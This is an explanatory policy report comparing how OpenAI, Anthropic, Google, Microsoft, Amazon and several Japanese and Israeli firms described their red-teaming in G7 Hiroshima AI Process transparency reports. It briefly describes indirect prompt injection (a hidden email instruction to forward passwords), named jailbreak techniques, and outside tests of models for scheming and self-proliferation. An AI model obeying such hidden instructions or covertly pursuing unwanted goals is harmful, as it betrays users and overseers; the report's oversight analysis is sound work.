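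The main objection to the present system is that developers can give unverified answers with almost no effort, so one that pays for thorough red-teaming gets little credit for it. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that companies with stronger practices have less reputational incentive to report if outsiders can't see the difference. They warn that readers and participants may come to regard the reports as one more compliance task or public relations exercise. They propose that organisations disclose which parts of a submission have been independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings. CAIDP wants the G7 to go further and turn the voluntary principles into enforceable law.

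The OECD checks almost nothing, but the organisation signs and publishes its answers, so a former employee or a journalist can embarrass it for a specific lie. This gives it a reason to avoid false statements but no reason to make detailed ones.

The lack of detail also undermines peer learning, which is the OECD's own aim. A start-up that wants to copy a larger company's red-teaming needs to know who the company hired, what they tried and which attacks worked. Version 1 doesn't require the company to report any of this.

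## What did the largest AI developers report about their red-teaming?

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon each described who red-teams their AI models and how. Anthropic mostly referred readers to its own website. In their answers on testing, none of the five described a specific weakness that red-teamers found in a model before its release, or a release it had delayed or changed because of one.

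Anthropic (10 pages), Amazon (23), Google (28), OpenAI (30) and Microsoft (60) all answered version 1 of the questionnaire in 2025. The page counts are from Bogen and colleagues. The companies wrote about red-teaming mostly in their answers to questions 1c (testing), 1f (outside expertise), 2b (use of test results), 2c (secure environments) and 3a(iii) (published results).

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the only report that gives a head count of red-teamers. Before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, the company worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. For several months, they had access to snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. Some snapshots had less developed safeguards, so testers could see how the model behaved with weaker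 protection.

These figures don't show how much testing took place. They would fit 100 people each spending five hours on the model, a total of 500 hours, or each spending two days a week on it for three months, a total of about 20,000 hours. The example was also nearly a year old when OpenAI filed, and the company gave no comparable numbers for later models such as o1 and GPT-4.5.

OpenAI uses both people and programs to attack its models, though it did not explain how the automated attacks work. It recruits outsiders through its Red Teaming Network, which it describes as a community of "trusted and experienced experts" from many fields. The word "trusted" suggests that OpenAI picks the members. It did not say whether it pays them or lets them publish what they find.

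OpenAI also named four organisations that have tested its models: the government-run US and UK AI Safety Institutes, and two independent research groups, METR and Apollo Research. METR tested the o1 model on tasks involving autonomy and AI research, and Apollo tested it for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developer does not want. OpenAI reports such findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models to describe their capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI therefore decides which outside findings go into its cards, and it did not say whether the testers may publish the rest.

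A fifth outside party, the security firm SpecterOps, simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI also calls this red-teaming, but it is weak evidence about the safety of the model itself because it tests whether an intruder could break into the company's systems rather than whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison.

The risks OpenAI listed were chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and model autonomy (the ability to act without human direction). It described a first risk assessment before development, repeated tests during it, safety evaluations before deployment, and monitoring and further tests afterwards. This schedule comes close to the code's "several checkpoints". However, OpenAI said only that red-team exercises "may" also take place periodically or after changes to the software, so it did not commit to running them at those times.

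In its answer to question 2b, OpenAI said that red-team findings "often" lead it to refine a model's instructions, retrain the model or add safeguards to the product. It said staff rank these fixes by impact, feasibility and the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI gave no example of an attack that had worked and then stopped working.

OpenAI described a rule that ties releases to test results, which the code lacks. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI may not deploy a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability, or further develop one that scores "Critical", without sufficient safeguards. A group of senior company leaders reviews the evaluations before a major launch, and a board committee oversees risk decisions. OpenAI did not report in these answers which of its models had reached either level, or whether the reviewers had ever rejected a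 launch.

For 2c, OpenAI said it uses secure environments when a model is unreleased, when tests involve sensitive data, and when a red-team exercise could leak information. It restricts access to approved users and logs what they do. For 3a, it said it publishes system cards for its most advanced models and other significant launches, and it linked to a dozen cards and addenda. The cards include safety evaluations, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm that they include red-teaming results. It "typically" publishes a card when a release advances the frontier or brings new kinds of risk, so a smaller update might not get one.

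### Anthropic

Anthropic wrote almost nothing about red-teaming on the form. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the term appears only in the OECD's questions. Questions 1c, 1f and 2b cover how a company tests, which outsiders help and what it does with the results. For all three, Anthropic directed readers to "Internal and External Risk Assessments", a section of its Transparency Hub, the part of its website about its models and safety practices.

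For 2c, Anthropic pointed to another section, "Security During External Testing". The title implies that some external testing takes place, but Anthropic doesn't state this in the answer itself. In the PDF version, Anthropic links all four answers to a single web page on its voluntary commitments, so readers have to find the right sections by their headings. It named no outside tester on the form and gave no methods, numbers, dates or list of tested risks.

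Anthropic gave fuller answers to some questions. It wrote a paragraph on how users know they are dealing with an AI system, covering sign-up reminders, disclaimers in the terms of service and messages within conversations. It also explained in its own words how it trains staff on security and on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks.

In its response to 3a(iii), Anthropic stated that "all of the information listed is included in publicly available documentation", which would cover the results of red-teaming. It added that it publishes a model card, system card or addendum with each model release. OpenAI did not promise to do this for every release. Anthropic linked to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, but did not repeat any of the results.

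The OECD article *Building trust in AI* presents Anthropic's Transparency Hub as a model for the industry and gives the company's reasons for keeping the material in one place. One reason is to make it more accessible. Anthropic had found that standard model cards were technically thorough but often failed to get the key facts across to non-specialists, so it created a simpler "model report" on the hub with the essential facts and evaluation results for each model.

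Anthropic also wanted to reduce duplicate work. The Hiroshima code and the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit call for similar information, such as how a company evaluates safety, but at different levels of detail. A company that responds to each separately can end up with several accounts of the same tests, which makes companies harder to compare. With a hub, the company can write one account and refer everyone to it.

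Anthropic also found, while updating its Responsible Scaling Policy, that evaluation methods can quickly go out of date. It wants reporting to stay flexible enough to keep up, which is easier when a company has one web page to revise instead of many questionnaires.

These are good reasons to have a hub, but weaker reasons to leave the OECD's form nearly empty. In the same OECD article, Anthropic praises the reporting framework for its standard structure, which should make companies easier to compare. But the structure helps only if companies put their answers in it. A reader who wants to compare how Anthropic and Google use outside testers can read Google's answer to 1f but has to leave the site and search for Anthropic's. Accessibility is also a reason to fill in the form, since two sentences and a link would help a non-specialist more than a link alone. Writing two sentences for each of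 the four questions would have taken Anthropic very little effort, and it could still have kept the details on the hub.

### Google

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming from other evaluations. Evaluations mostly look for known risks, while red-teaming looks for unknown ones as well. Google has two internal red teams. The AI Red Team imitates attackers, using other Google teams' intelligence about real hackers, and studies how AI features could create security holes. The Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses before a product launches, and its name suggests it concentrates on harmful content. Google did not give the size of either team.

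Google also trains AI agents to attack other AI systems, an approach that draws on its work on game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. It has used these agents to test for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. For example, an assistant with access to a user's inbox might open an email containing a hidden instruction to forward all passwords to a stranger. Google wrote that the tests helped it understand how vulnerable its systems were and decide how to respond, but its submission left out the attacks' success rate.

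The strongest part of Google's submission is the answer to 1f, on outside experts. For Gemini 1.5, external groups designed their own methods for testing particular subjects. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week. Some attacked the model by hand and described what they found, while others built automatic tests and reported numerical results. This is more informative about independence than OpenAI's head count, because testers who design their own attacks can examine weaknesses the developer would prefer they didn't.

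But Google named none of these groups. It said only that they included domain experts and "a government body". Without names, a reader can't ask the testers whether they agree with Google's account, or check whether they have a financial interest in the company. Google also did not say what access the groups had, beyond "secure access", or whether they could publish their findings. The groups reported their results to Google's staff and governance bodies.

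The other outside testing that Google described is more open. Hackers can attack its systems at live events such as DEF CON, a large hacker convention. Google also pays people who report flaws through a rewards programme that has run since 2010 and now covers AI products. Google and other companies set up a fund, initially of $10 million, for independent research on testing advanced models. The fund may produce better attack methods, but funding research does not by itself let outsiders test a particular model.

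Google gave four examples of risks that it tests for: self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, persuasion and harm to children. The list doesn't include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are the first group of risks in the code. Google introduced its examples with "such as", so it may test for these too.

Google's answer to question 2b hardly addresses the question. Google wrote that red-teaming assesses systems for weaknesses and that its teams share information, and referred to 1c for more detail. Elsewhere in the submission, it wrote that it uses external results to reduce risks and improve its evaluations, and that application test results help inform launch decisions. A council at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, also reviews evaluation data, and the council's decisions influence releases.

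The only concrete release decision in Google's submission is that it released Gemini 2.0 gradually, through trusted testers and in some countries first, because the model's ability to handle several types of media made its possible outputs more complex. That is a sensible precaution, but Google did not attribute it to red-team findings.

Google tests both before and after launch, for instance by checking whether a problem in one product has also appeared in others. It runs its tests on its own infrastructure. Under 3a(iii), it confirmed that the results of red-teaming "can be found in technical reports and model cards", but it did not report any results or name specific documents.

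### Microsoft

Microsoft gave the clearest account of who tests what. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company's AI Red Team dates from 2018, includes experts from several disciplines and works independently of the product teams. The team manually attacks the models and products that Microsoft designates as high-risk. Product teams generally red-team everything else themselves, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch.

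This division is reasonable for a company with so many products, but it makes correctly identifying high-risk products very important. If Microsoft wrongly classifies a product as low-risk, the people who built it will probably be the ones attacking it, and they may share the blind spots that caused the mistake. The submission does not include the number of products in each group or the size of the AI Red Team, although it includes other figures, such as the 1,020 people who attended a live event on responsible AI.

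It combines manual red-teaming with two kinds of automation. In automated red-teaming, a program takes attacks that people have written and tries many variations of them. Microsoft released one of its tools for this, PyRIT, to the public in February 2024, and said that developers had copied it more than 200 times. The other kind, which the company calls systematic measurement, works in four steps:

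1. An AI model plays a hostile user and holds conversations with the system under test.
2. A second AI model judges each conversation, following instructions from human experts.
3. Staff compare some of its judgements with human ones and adjust the instructions.
4. Microsoft calculates how often the system produced harmful content and uses the figures to choose what to fix.

Microsoft expanded this pipeline in 2024 to cover election information and copyrighted material such as song lyrics, and to test more image and audio features. It also specially trained parts of the pipeline to write more effective attacks. These details would help a smaller company build something similar, but the answers on testing contain no scores, so they would not show a customer how Microsoft's products had performed.

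Microsoft names no outside experts in its long answer to 1f. Before it deploys a highly capable model, it involves qualified external experts, but only "as appropriate", in evaluating three high-risk capabilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. Outsiders have also written test prompts, advised on how to define particular harms and helped to adapt tests to other languages. Much of this work is useful preparation for testing but does not necessarily involve attacking a model. Microsoft chooses the outside evaluators, and those who test through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) need credentials from the company.

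Microsoft's AI Red Team tests deployed systems again around events such as elections and when new attack techniques appear. Microsoft named two techniques its experts had discovered for getting round a model's safeguards, Crescendo and Skeleton Key, and has published information about them. These are the closest thing to red-team findings in any of the five submissions, but Microsoft did not report which of its products the techniques had worked on, or how often.

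In response to 2b, Microsoft wrote that measurement helps it rank fixes and check whether they work. The example it gave, extending its tests to audio, doesn't show a test leading to a change in a product. Elsewhere, Microsoft said that if it finds a high-risk capability it can't sufficiently control, it will pause development and deployment until it can, but it did not report ever having done so.

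The answer to question 2c is unusually precise. The AI Red Team creates a secure virtual machine (an isolated computer simulated in software) for testing "whenever possible", so the developer acknowledges that some tests take place without one. Staff need specific permission for every operation on the stored results.

In answer to question 3a, Microsoft described its model cards, technical reports and 40 Transparency Notes, which explain what its platform services can and cannot do. It did not go through the OECD's list of items, so it is unclear from the answer whether these documents include red-teaming results. One linked report, on the safety training of its Phi-3 models, describes a "break-fix" cycle. The name suggests that testers broke the model and engineers then repaired it, the kind of sequence question 2b was meant to elicit.

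### Amazon

Amazon filed six months after the others and mostly limited its answers to its Nova family of models. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company wrote that its staff, automated tools and third parties red-team its advanced models for safety, security, privacy, fairness and truthfulness. It hires specialised firms and academics for subjects such as chemical and biological weapons.

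It combines this work with benchmarks and uplift studies. An uplift study measures whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task. Researchers might give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, then compare how well each group plans a laboratory procedure. This can reveal a risk that red-teaming misses, because a model may help a novice through 50 small steps without giving any single alarming answer.

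In answer to question 1f, on outside experts, Amazon mainly described partnerships. It mentioned industry forums, research grants, university centres and a network of internal and external red-teamers, but did not name anyone who had tested a Nova model. Under question 2h, on how organisations deal with vulnerabilities, Amazon disclosed that Nemesys Insights had assessed Nova Premier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that METR had evaluated the model's ability to automate AI research.

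Amazon described this as "independent verification". It did not explain what access the two organisations had, who set the scope of their work or whether they could publish their conclusions. Even so, Amazon and OpenAI were the only two of the five companies to name the outsiders involved together with the model and the risk they examined.

Amazon tests its models during training, before deployment, and again before any major update that could make them substantially more capable. Under its Frontier Model Safety Framework, it must put safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches one of its danger thresholds. Amazon claimed that its assessments "help our models remain within defined safety thresholds before release". This wording is odd because a test can show whether a model is below a threshold but can't keep it there. Amazon implies that Nova Premier passed but doesn't explicitly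 report a result.

Amazon's answers to 2b and 2c contain little detail. It said testing provides "actionable insights" that lead to specific safeguards, but did not name any. It also said it runs tests in "secure compute environments" with controlled access, and referred readers to an appendix of its framework for more. For 3a, it pointed to technical reports, short documents called service cards and a separate evaluation report on Nova Premier. It said that report covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but did not repeat the findings or answer the OECD's list item by item.

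### Later submissions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have since filed again. Google probably has too, because the OECD lists an American report dated 2 October 2026 without a name, as it does Google's report of April 2025. Amazon had no second report on the list by late November 2026, although its yearly deadline had passed.

The 2025 answers therefore record what the companies chose to report that year, and their practices have since changed. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), for instance, announced an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents. The company's April 2025 answer to 1f had named no outside testers.

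### The five submissions against the checklist

The table compares the 2025 submissions with the eight-item checklist. The marks are this reference's own, and they are generous. "Stated" means the company gave at least one specific fact under that item, even if it left out the rest. OpenAI, which named its testers, therefore gets the same mark as Microsoft, which mentioned testers without naming them. "Linked only" means the company gave no specific fact but pointed to a document on the subject, whether or not that document contains the detail. "Absent" means the company did neither.

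A few marks are close calls. OpenAI gets "absent" for internal testers because it described its external testers but hardly mentioned its own staff. Microsoft gets "linked only" for findings because it named two attack techniques but gave no results for any product. Amazon gets "linked only" for its secure environment because its answer adds little to the wording of the question, and "absent" for changes because the document it cited under 2b is a general policy that doesn't record what Amazon fixed.

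| Checklist item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testers | Absent | Linked only | Stated | Stated | Linked only |
| 2. External testers and their independence | Stated | Linked only | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 3. Methods | Stated | Linked only | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 4. Risks covered | Stated | Linked only | Stated | Stated | Stated |
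| 5. Timing | Stated | Linked only | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| 6. Secure environment | Stated | Linked only | Stated | Stated | Linked only |
| 7. Findings | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only |
| 8. What was changed as a result | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only | Linked only | Absent |

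## What did the other participants report?

Twenty of the 25 first-round submissions came from organisations other than the five largest developers. This comparison covers eight of them. Three are from smaller model developers (AI21 in Israel, and Preferred Networks and ABEJA in Japan), and five are from large Japanese technology and telecoms groups (NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and KDDI). All eight are titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The findings below may not hold for the other 12, which include SoftBank and Rakuten, enterprise software firms such as Salesforce, and the very small participants.

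In their answers to question 1c, about how they test, only AI21, Fujitsu and NTT said they already attack AI models or ask others to do so. NEC used the term "red teaming" for conventional security tests. Preferred Networks was still considering red teaming, and ABEJA, Hitachi and KDDI did not mention it.

These answers date from 2025. The five large groups filed again in October 2026, but the OECD had listed no second report from AI21, Preferred Networks or ABEJA by late November.

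### Red-teaming a product built on someone else's model

Many companies that use AI do not train their own models. Suppose a telecoms company pays for access to another firm's model and turns it into a customer-service chatbot. It writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to help pages and customer accounts, and adds a filter for abusive language. The company's testers can attack all of these parts, for example by asking for another customer's address, trying to talk the chatbot into promising a refund, or hiding an instruction in a help page to see whether the chatbot obeys it.

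The company usually can't examine the model's training data or its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It often can't retrain the model. If its testers find a weakness, the company can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, block certain requests, limit which documents the chatbot can open, warn the model's developer or switch to another model.

A deployer's red-teaming therefore covers less than a developer's, but it can find problems that the developer could not. The developer tested the model without knowing about the telecoms company's customer accounts, so it could not test whether the model would reveal a customer's phone bill to someone else. A model may do this even if it reliably refuses to explain nerve agents.

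NTT divides its testing along similar lines. It seeks third-party red-teaming for large language models used by the general public. It also supplies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a model looks up an organisation's documents and writes an answer from them. When these are used inside a particular organisation, NTT's own teams carry out "functional and operational checks". Unlike red-teaming, which tests how a system responds to hostile users, such checks normally test whether it works for ordinary ones.

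Giving priority to public systems makes sense because anyone can attack them, but employees can also misuse internal systems, for example to read colleagues' salaries. NTT limits which documents users can reach and evaluates commercial guardrails, which are filters that block dangerous requests or answers. NTT did not describe anyone trying to get round these defences.

NTT also does not make clear whose models the third party attacks. In one answer, it wrote that its systems use existing models, which it does not train further. In another, it described how it cleans the training data for "the LLMs we provide". If NTT controls the model, it can respond to a red team's findings by retraining it, but otherwise it may have to work around the problem.

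In its answer to 1f, on outside expertise, NTT cites international discussions, industry groups and academic exchanges that help it revise its definitions of risk. It does not mention the third-party red-teamers there, so a reader who compared companies only on 1f would miss NTT's best evidence of external testing.

### The smaller model developers

AI21 gave the most detailed account of red-teaming of the eight. The company has 60 tenets, or rules for how its models should behave, some of which prohibit a model from presenting itself as human. For each tenet, testers use thousands of "attack prompts" designed to make the model break the rule. AI21 runs several rounds of these attacks, with human review. It also uses public benchmarks, including ToxiGen, which covers hateful language, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

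AI21 did not report how many attacks succeeded. With 120,000 prompts, a success rate of 1% would mean 1,200 successful attacks. A reader would also want to know whether the rate fell between the first round and the last.

For 1f, AI21 repeated much of its answer to 1c. It hires outside testing firms to evaluate its models independently, and often runs the same tests itself to compare the results. It did not name the firms, but according to its white paper on the Jamba 1.5 models, Enkrypt AI red-teamed Jamba 1.5 Mini and found vulnerabilities. The findings shaped a dataset for further safety training in the areas where the model posed significant risk. AI21 published the training data.

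This would have been an excellent answer to question 2b, on how test results lead to action, because it identifies the tester, the model and the fix. On the form, AI21 wrote only that it uses results to improve the model in later training and usually gives higher priority to risks that overlap.

Preferred Networks, which develops the Japanese language model PLaMo, answered question 1c in one sentence: "We are considering implementing red team testing for our LLM products." In its answer to 1f, it added that an external organisation would do the testing. Elsewhere in the submission, the company wrote that it had already launched PLaMo as a product, so it seems to have released at least one model before settling on a red-teaming plan.

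But under 2e, on intellectual property, the company wrote that it conducts red-teaming "as necessary", and under 2h it wrote that products undergo red-teaming and third-party evaluations before release, again as necessary. Perhaps it red-teams some products but not its language models, or perhaps it was describing a policy under which no test had yet been necessary. The reporting process did not require anyone to resolve the contradiction before publication.

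The company also planned to evaluate its systems with the safety dataset AnswerCarefully and BBQ, a benchmark that measures social bias in a model's answers. It intended to use the OWASP Top 10 for language models, a list of common security risks such as instructions hidden in a document. The company does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it.

Preferred Networks' answer to 1c is still one of the more useful ones, because a customer who reads that red-teaming is only under consideration knows to ask about it before buying. The company could have made itself look better by writing "we red-team as appropriate".

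ABEJA publishes a language model in a public repository, which makes tests before release especially important. Once other people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies. ABEJA's staff read the research literature to find accepted test methods, and the company releases only models that pass predefined tests. It takes similar steps for large-scale additional training.

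On paper, this is stricter than the code, which does not tell a developer to hold back a model that fails. But ABEJA did not name the tests or the score a model needs to pass, so readers can't tell what the tests cover or how demanding they are. In response to 1f, it wrote that it had consulted an advisory council of outside experts before development, when there was no finished model for them to attack.

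### Security tests and automated scans

In its answer to 1c, NEC uses the label "Red teaming" for ordinary computer security. Depending on the level of security a system needs, NEC requires or recommends that developers scan for vulnerabilities or arrange penetration tests, in which authorised hackers try to break in. Its internal security teams provide these tests.

Before shipment, NEC uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS suits a bug that lets an intruder copy a password database. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, because nobody has broken in and the software may be working as its programmers intended. NEC does test for some problems of this kind by inspecting AI systems before shipment with a dataset it built to detect bias.

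NEC had an unusual interpretation of "independent external testing". It wrote that an in-house team, or security specialists from another NEC group company, can do this testing if they are not part of the project. This is close to what BSA asked of the G7 in 2023, and NEC could read the phrase this way because it was not defined.

NEC reported that external parties conduct security assessments of its generative AI, and that it shares the risks they find with the divisions that develop and sell the models, which then discuss countermeasures. It did not name the assessors or say whether they attack the model itself or only the servers around it.

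Fujitsu was the only one of the eight to name its own attack tool. Its LLM Vulnerability Scanner automatically checks a model against more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities. Fujitsu developed the underlying technology with Ben Gurion University in Israel, and said the scanner can monitor risks before a model is deployed and while it is in use. Fujitsu listed a second tool, LLM Guardrail, under testing, although it is mainly a defence that blocks attacks.

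The 7,700 figure is the number of weaknesses the scanner looks for, not the number it has found. Fujitsu did not report which of its products it had scanned or whether a scan is compulsory. Like a benchmark, a fixed catalogue covers only known problems, but it is a good way to check for old weaknesses after every update, a task that would exhaust a human team.

The OECD wrote in *Shaping trustworthy AI* that several early participants use "red and purple teaming", but did not name them. In purple teaming, attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work together. For example, an attacker shows a defender how a trick gets past a filter, the defender changes the filter, and the attacker tries again that afternoon. In a conventional exercise, the defenders might wait three weeks for the red team's report. None of the eight companies used the term "purple teaming" in its answers on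 testing. Fujitsu came closest, linking to an announcement about AI agents that specialise in attack and defence and collaborate with one another.

Fujitsu cited "AISI" as a source of outside expertise without spelling out the name. Fujitsu is a Japanese company, so it may have meant the Japan AI Safety Institute, but Britain had a body with the same initials. Fujitsu did not say whether AISI had tested a Fujitsu system or only given advice.

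Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* would have given the Japanese companies a ready structure for their answers. It divides red-teaming into three processes, and its supporting documents include sample attack scenarios, results records and a final report. None of the seven Japanese companies cited the guide in its answers on testing, though several cited the Japanese government's broader AI Guidelines for Business. A company may have followed the red-teaming guide without mentioning it, but a reader can't tell from the answers.

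### Interviews, advisers and quality assurance

KDDI described interviews in its answer to 1c. During the planning of an AI system, staff fill in a checklist of risks, and internal auditors then question them about their answers. KDDI also consults an advisory board of outside experts when needed, and cited the board again in its answer to 1f.

This can be useful, since an auditor might learn that a planned chatbot will have access to medical records and ask whether it needs them. But question 1c is about whether a system is fit to leave development, and at the planning stage there may be no system to test. KDDI tests later, in an environment isolated from its commercial service. Its checklist gives examples of test methods for each item, but KDDI's answers don't include any of them.

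KDDI's omission matters more because the group also develops models. Its subsidiary ELYZA removes offensive and other harmful material from training data, partly by hand, but KDDI did not report whether anyone red-teams ELYZA's models after training. Filtering the data doesn't replace that testing, since a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer.

Hitachi relies on an organisation independent of the development process to verify the quality of its AI systems, and on customers' acceptance tests, which usually check whether a product does what the contract promised. Hitachi called the verifier a "third-party organization", but it is unclear whether it is outside the company or, as at NEC, only outside the project. For 1f, Hitachi mentioned external advisers on its AI Supervisory Committee.

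KDDI, ABEJA and Hitachi all answered question 1f by describing their advisers, which its wording allows. A board of professors may spot a risk that engineers have overlooked, but someone still has to test the product by trying to break it.

Seven of the eight companies said they had no incentive programme, such as a bug bounty, and Fujitsu did not answer that part of question 1e. AI21 said it hires experts instead. Most of the companies do accept reports from outsiders, who may find problems by accident but, without a reward, have less reason to look for them.

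### When is "not applicable" a fair answer?

TELUS Digital said it deploys no advanced AI systems. If that is right, "not applicable" is a reasonable answer to questions about tests before release, and a better one than a page of general principles.

The G7 set no technical threshold for "advanced" AI, so each company can decide whether its products qualify. A firm that offers customers a chatbot built on another company's model could treat it as ordinary software and skip the questions, although outsiders can attack it in all the ways described above. To make its answer credible, a company would need to add a sentence saying what AI it does use or sell. A school that only lets its teachers use a commercial writing assistant could then reasonably skip the questions, but a school that gives pupils its own tutoring bot would still need to answer them.

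Hitachi in effect answered 1c with a partial "not applicable", writing that it does not develop or provide its own large language models and "therefore" does not conduct third-party assessments of them. That is a fair reason not to test for dangerous knowledge a model learned in training, since that testing is mostly the model developer's job, but it is not a good reason to skip red-teaming the systems Hitachi builds with other companies' models.

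The stakes may also be higher at Hitachi than at a typical software firm. In its answer on technical standards, Hitachi said it has developed AI for controlling industrial plants. The code lists the control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure among the risks for testers to consider. A red team could feed false sensor readings to a plant controller, even one without a language model, and check whether it shuts down safely. Hitachi may do this as part of its quality checks, but it did not say so.

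### The eight submissions against the checklist

The table applies the eight-item checklist to the first three sections of each submission, which contain the questions on testing. "Stated" and "linked only" mean the same as in the comparison of the five largest developers, and "planned" means a company described only what it intended to do. Companies missing from a row gave nothing specific. The marks are generous and count any test of an AI system, even if the company didn't call it red-teaming.

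| Checklist item | Stated | Planned or linked only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testers | NEC | None |
| 2. External testers and their independence | AI21, NTT, NEC, Hitachi | Preferred Networks (planned) |
| 3. Methods | AI21, NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi | Preferred Networks (planned) |
| 4. Risks covered | AI21, NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi | Preferred Networks (planned) |
| 5. Timing | All eight | None |
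| 6. Secure environment | Preferred Networks, NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI | None |
| 7. Findings | None | AI21, ABEJA (linked only) |
| 8. What was changed as a result | None | None |

Some of these marks were hard to decide. Fujitsu is not in row 2 because it cited AISI as a source of knowledge, not as a tester. Hitachi is in that row because it used the words "third-party", even though the verifier may belong to the Hitachi group. AI21 and ABEJA are marked "linked only" for findings because they said they publish such material in papers or blogs but did not point to a particular result.

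Preferred Networks, NTT, Hitachi and KDDI all keep tests away from the systems that customers use, so a failed test doesn't disrupt the live service. This separation does not necessarily stop a tester from copying an unreleased model or a dangerous answer, so the results in row 6 are weaker than they look. NEC's description is more reassuring because the company blocks outside networks and requires testers to authenticate themselves.

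No participant gave results in rows 7 and 8, and several companies said they give this information to customers instead. NTT reports test results for its RAG systems to the customers concerned, and Fujitsu may include an evaluation of a model's vulnerabilities in its contract process. A large customer can insist on seeing these documents before it signs, but the members of the public who later use its chatbot can't.

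In row 4, companies mostly named bias, offensive or false answers, and security flaws as risks. None of the eight mentioned testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or copy themselves. That may be proportionate for a company that sells document search to offices, but AI21, Preferred Networks and ABEJA develop their own models, so they can't simply leave those tests to a supplier.

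Hitachi appears in five rows of the table and AI21 in only four of the "stated" entries. But AI21 described thousands of attacks for each of its rules, while Hitachi described none. The checklist shows how many subjects a company covered, and a company can cover most of them without ever trying to make its AI misbehave.

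## How much did the answers leave out?

None of the 13 submissions compared above reports what a red team found in a particular model or gives an example of a weakness that the company then fixed. Most do report when and how the company tests and which risks it looks for.

### The items most often missing

The table adds together the checklist marks of the five largest developers and the eight other organisations.

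| Checklist item | Stated | Linked or planned | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal testers | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 2. External testers and their independence | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Methods | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Risks covered | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Timing | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Secure environment | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Findings | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 8. What was changed as a result | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The 13 organisations are just over half of the 25 that reported in the first round, and they are not a random sample. But even if the other 12 all described their findings and fixes in full, most of the organisations that reported in that round still left them out.

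The lack of detail about internal testers is more surprising. Only Google, Microsoft and NEC gave a specific fact about the employees who do the testing. Any company knows who its own testers are, and an attacker gains very little from learning how many there are, what they specialize in or how long they spent testing.

The totals for the other items flatter the companies, because a single fact earned a "stated". For timing, "before release" was enough.

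Some of the linked system cards are long and detailed, so a "linked" mark does not mean that a company hides its results. For findings, seven companies told readers that results exist elsewhere, and the other six did not point to any.

### What three outside studies found

The OECD's working paper of September 2025, by Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito, covers the 20 submissions published by then. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's ten-point summary of the paper, reports that many organisations use AI-assisted tools and adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tend to have more advanced methods. In its press release, the OECD (2025) wrote that many organisations are developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks.

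The OECD can't measure an increase from a single round of reports without earlier answers from the same organisations. Some companies described their own progress, but the OECD did not check those accounts. The OECD also runs the reporting framework and wants more organisations to join, so it has a reason to emphasise good news. It does call the paper's findings "preliminary insights" and acknowledge that readers sometimes can't compare the reports.

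For the University of Tokyo study, Ema and colleagues interviewed the people who had written the answers at seven Japanese companies and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). They held the interviews online in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. The interviewees spoke anonymously and not on behalf of their employers. Some companies shared a session, and in some interviews the researchers ran out of time before they had asked everything.

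The study has no findings about red-teaming. The sample questions in the paper cover the benefits of the framework, whether outsiders can verify the answers and how much companies should publish about risks, but not how anyone tests a model. The closest finding is that companies that sell to other businesses wrote their reports partly to inform customers about matters such as testing procedures. These companies often had documents ready for customers but were less used to explaining the same things to the public.

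The interviews also can't show what small organisations found difficult. Bogen and colleagues class all 11 companies as large in their table of submissions. By June, the researchers had approached eight organisations without success, including all five from the first batch with fewer than 250 employees. (Anthropic, another of the eight, is among the interviewees thanked in the team's July slides.) Because the interviews were anonymous, readers also can't match a complaint about an unclear question to the answer that resulted.

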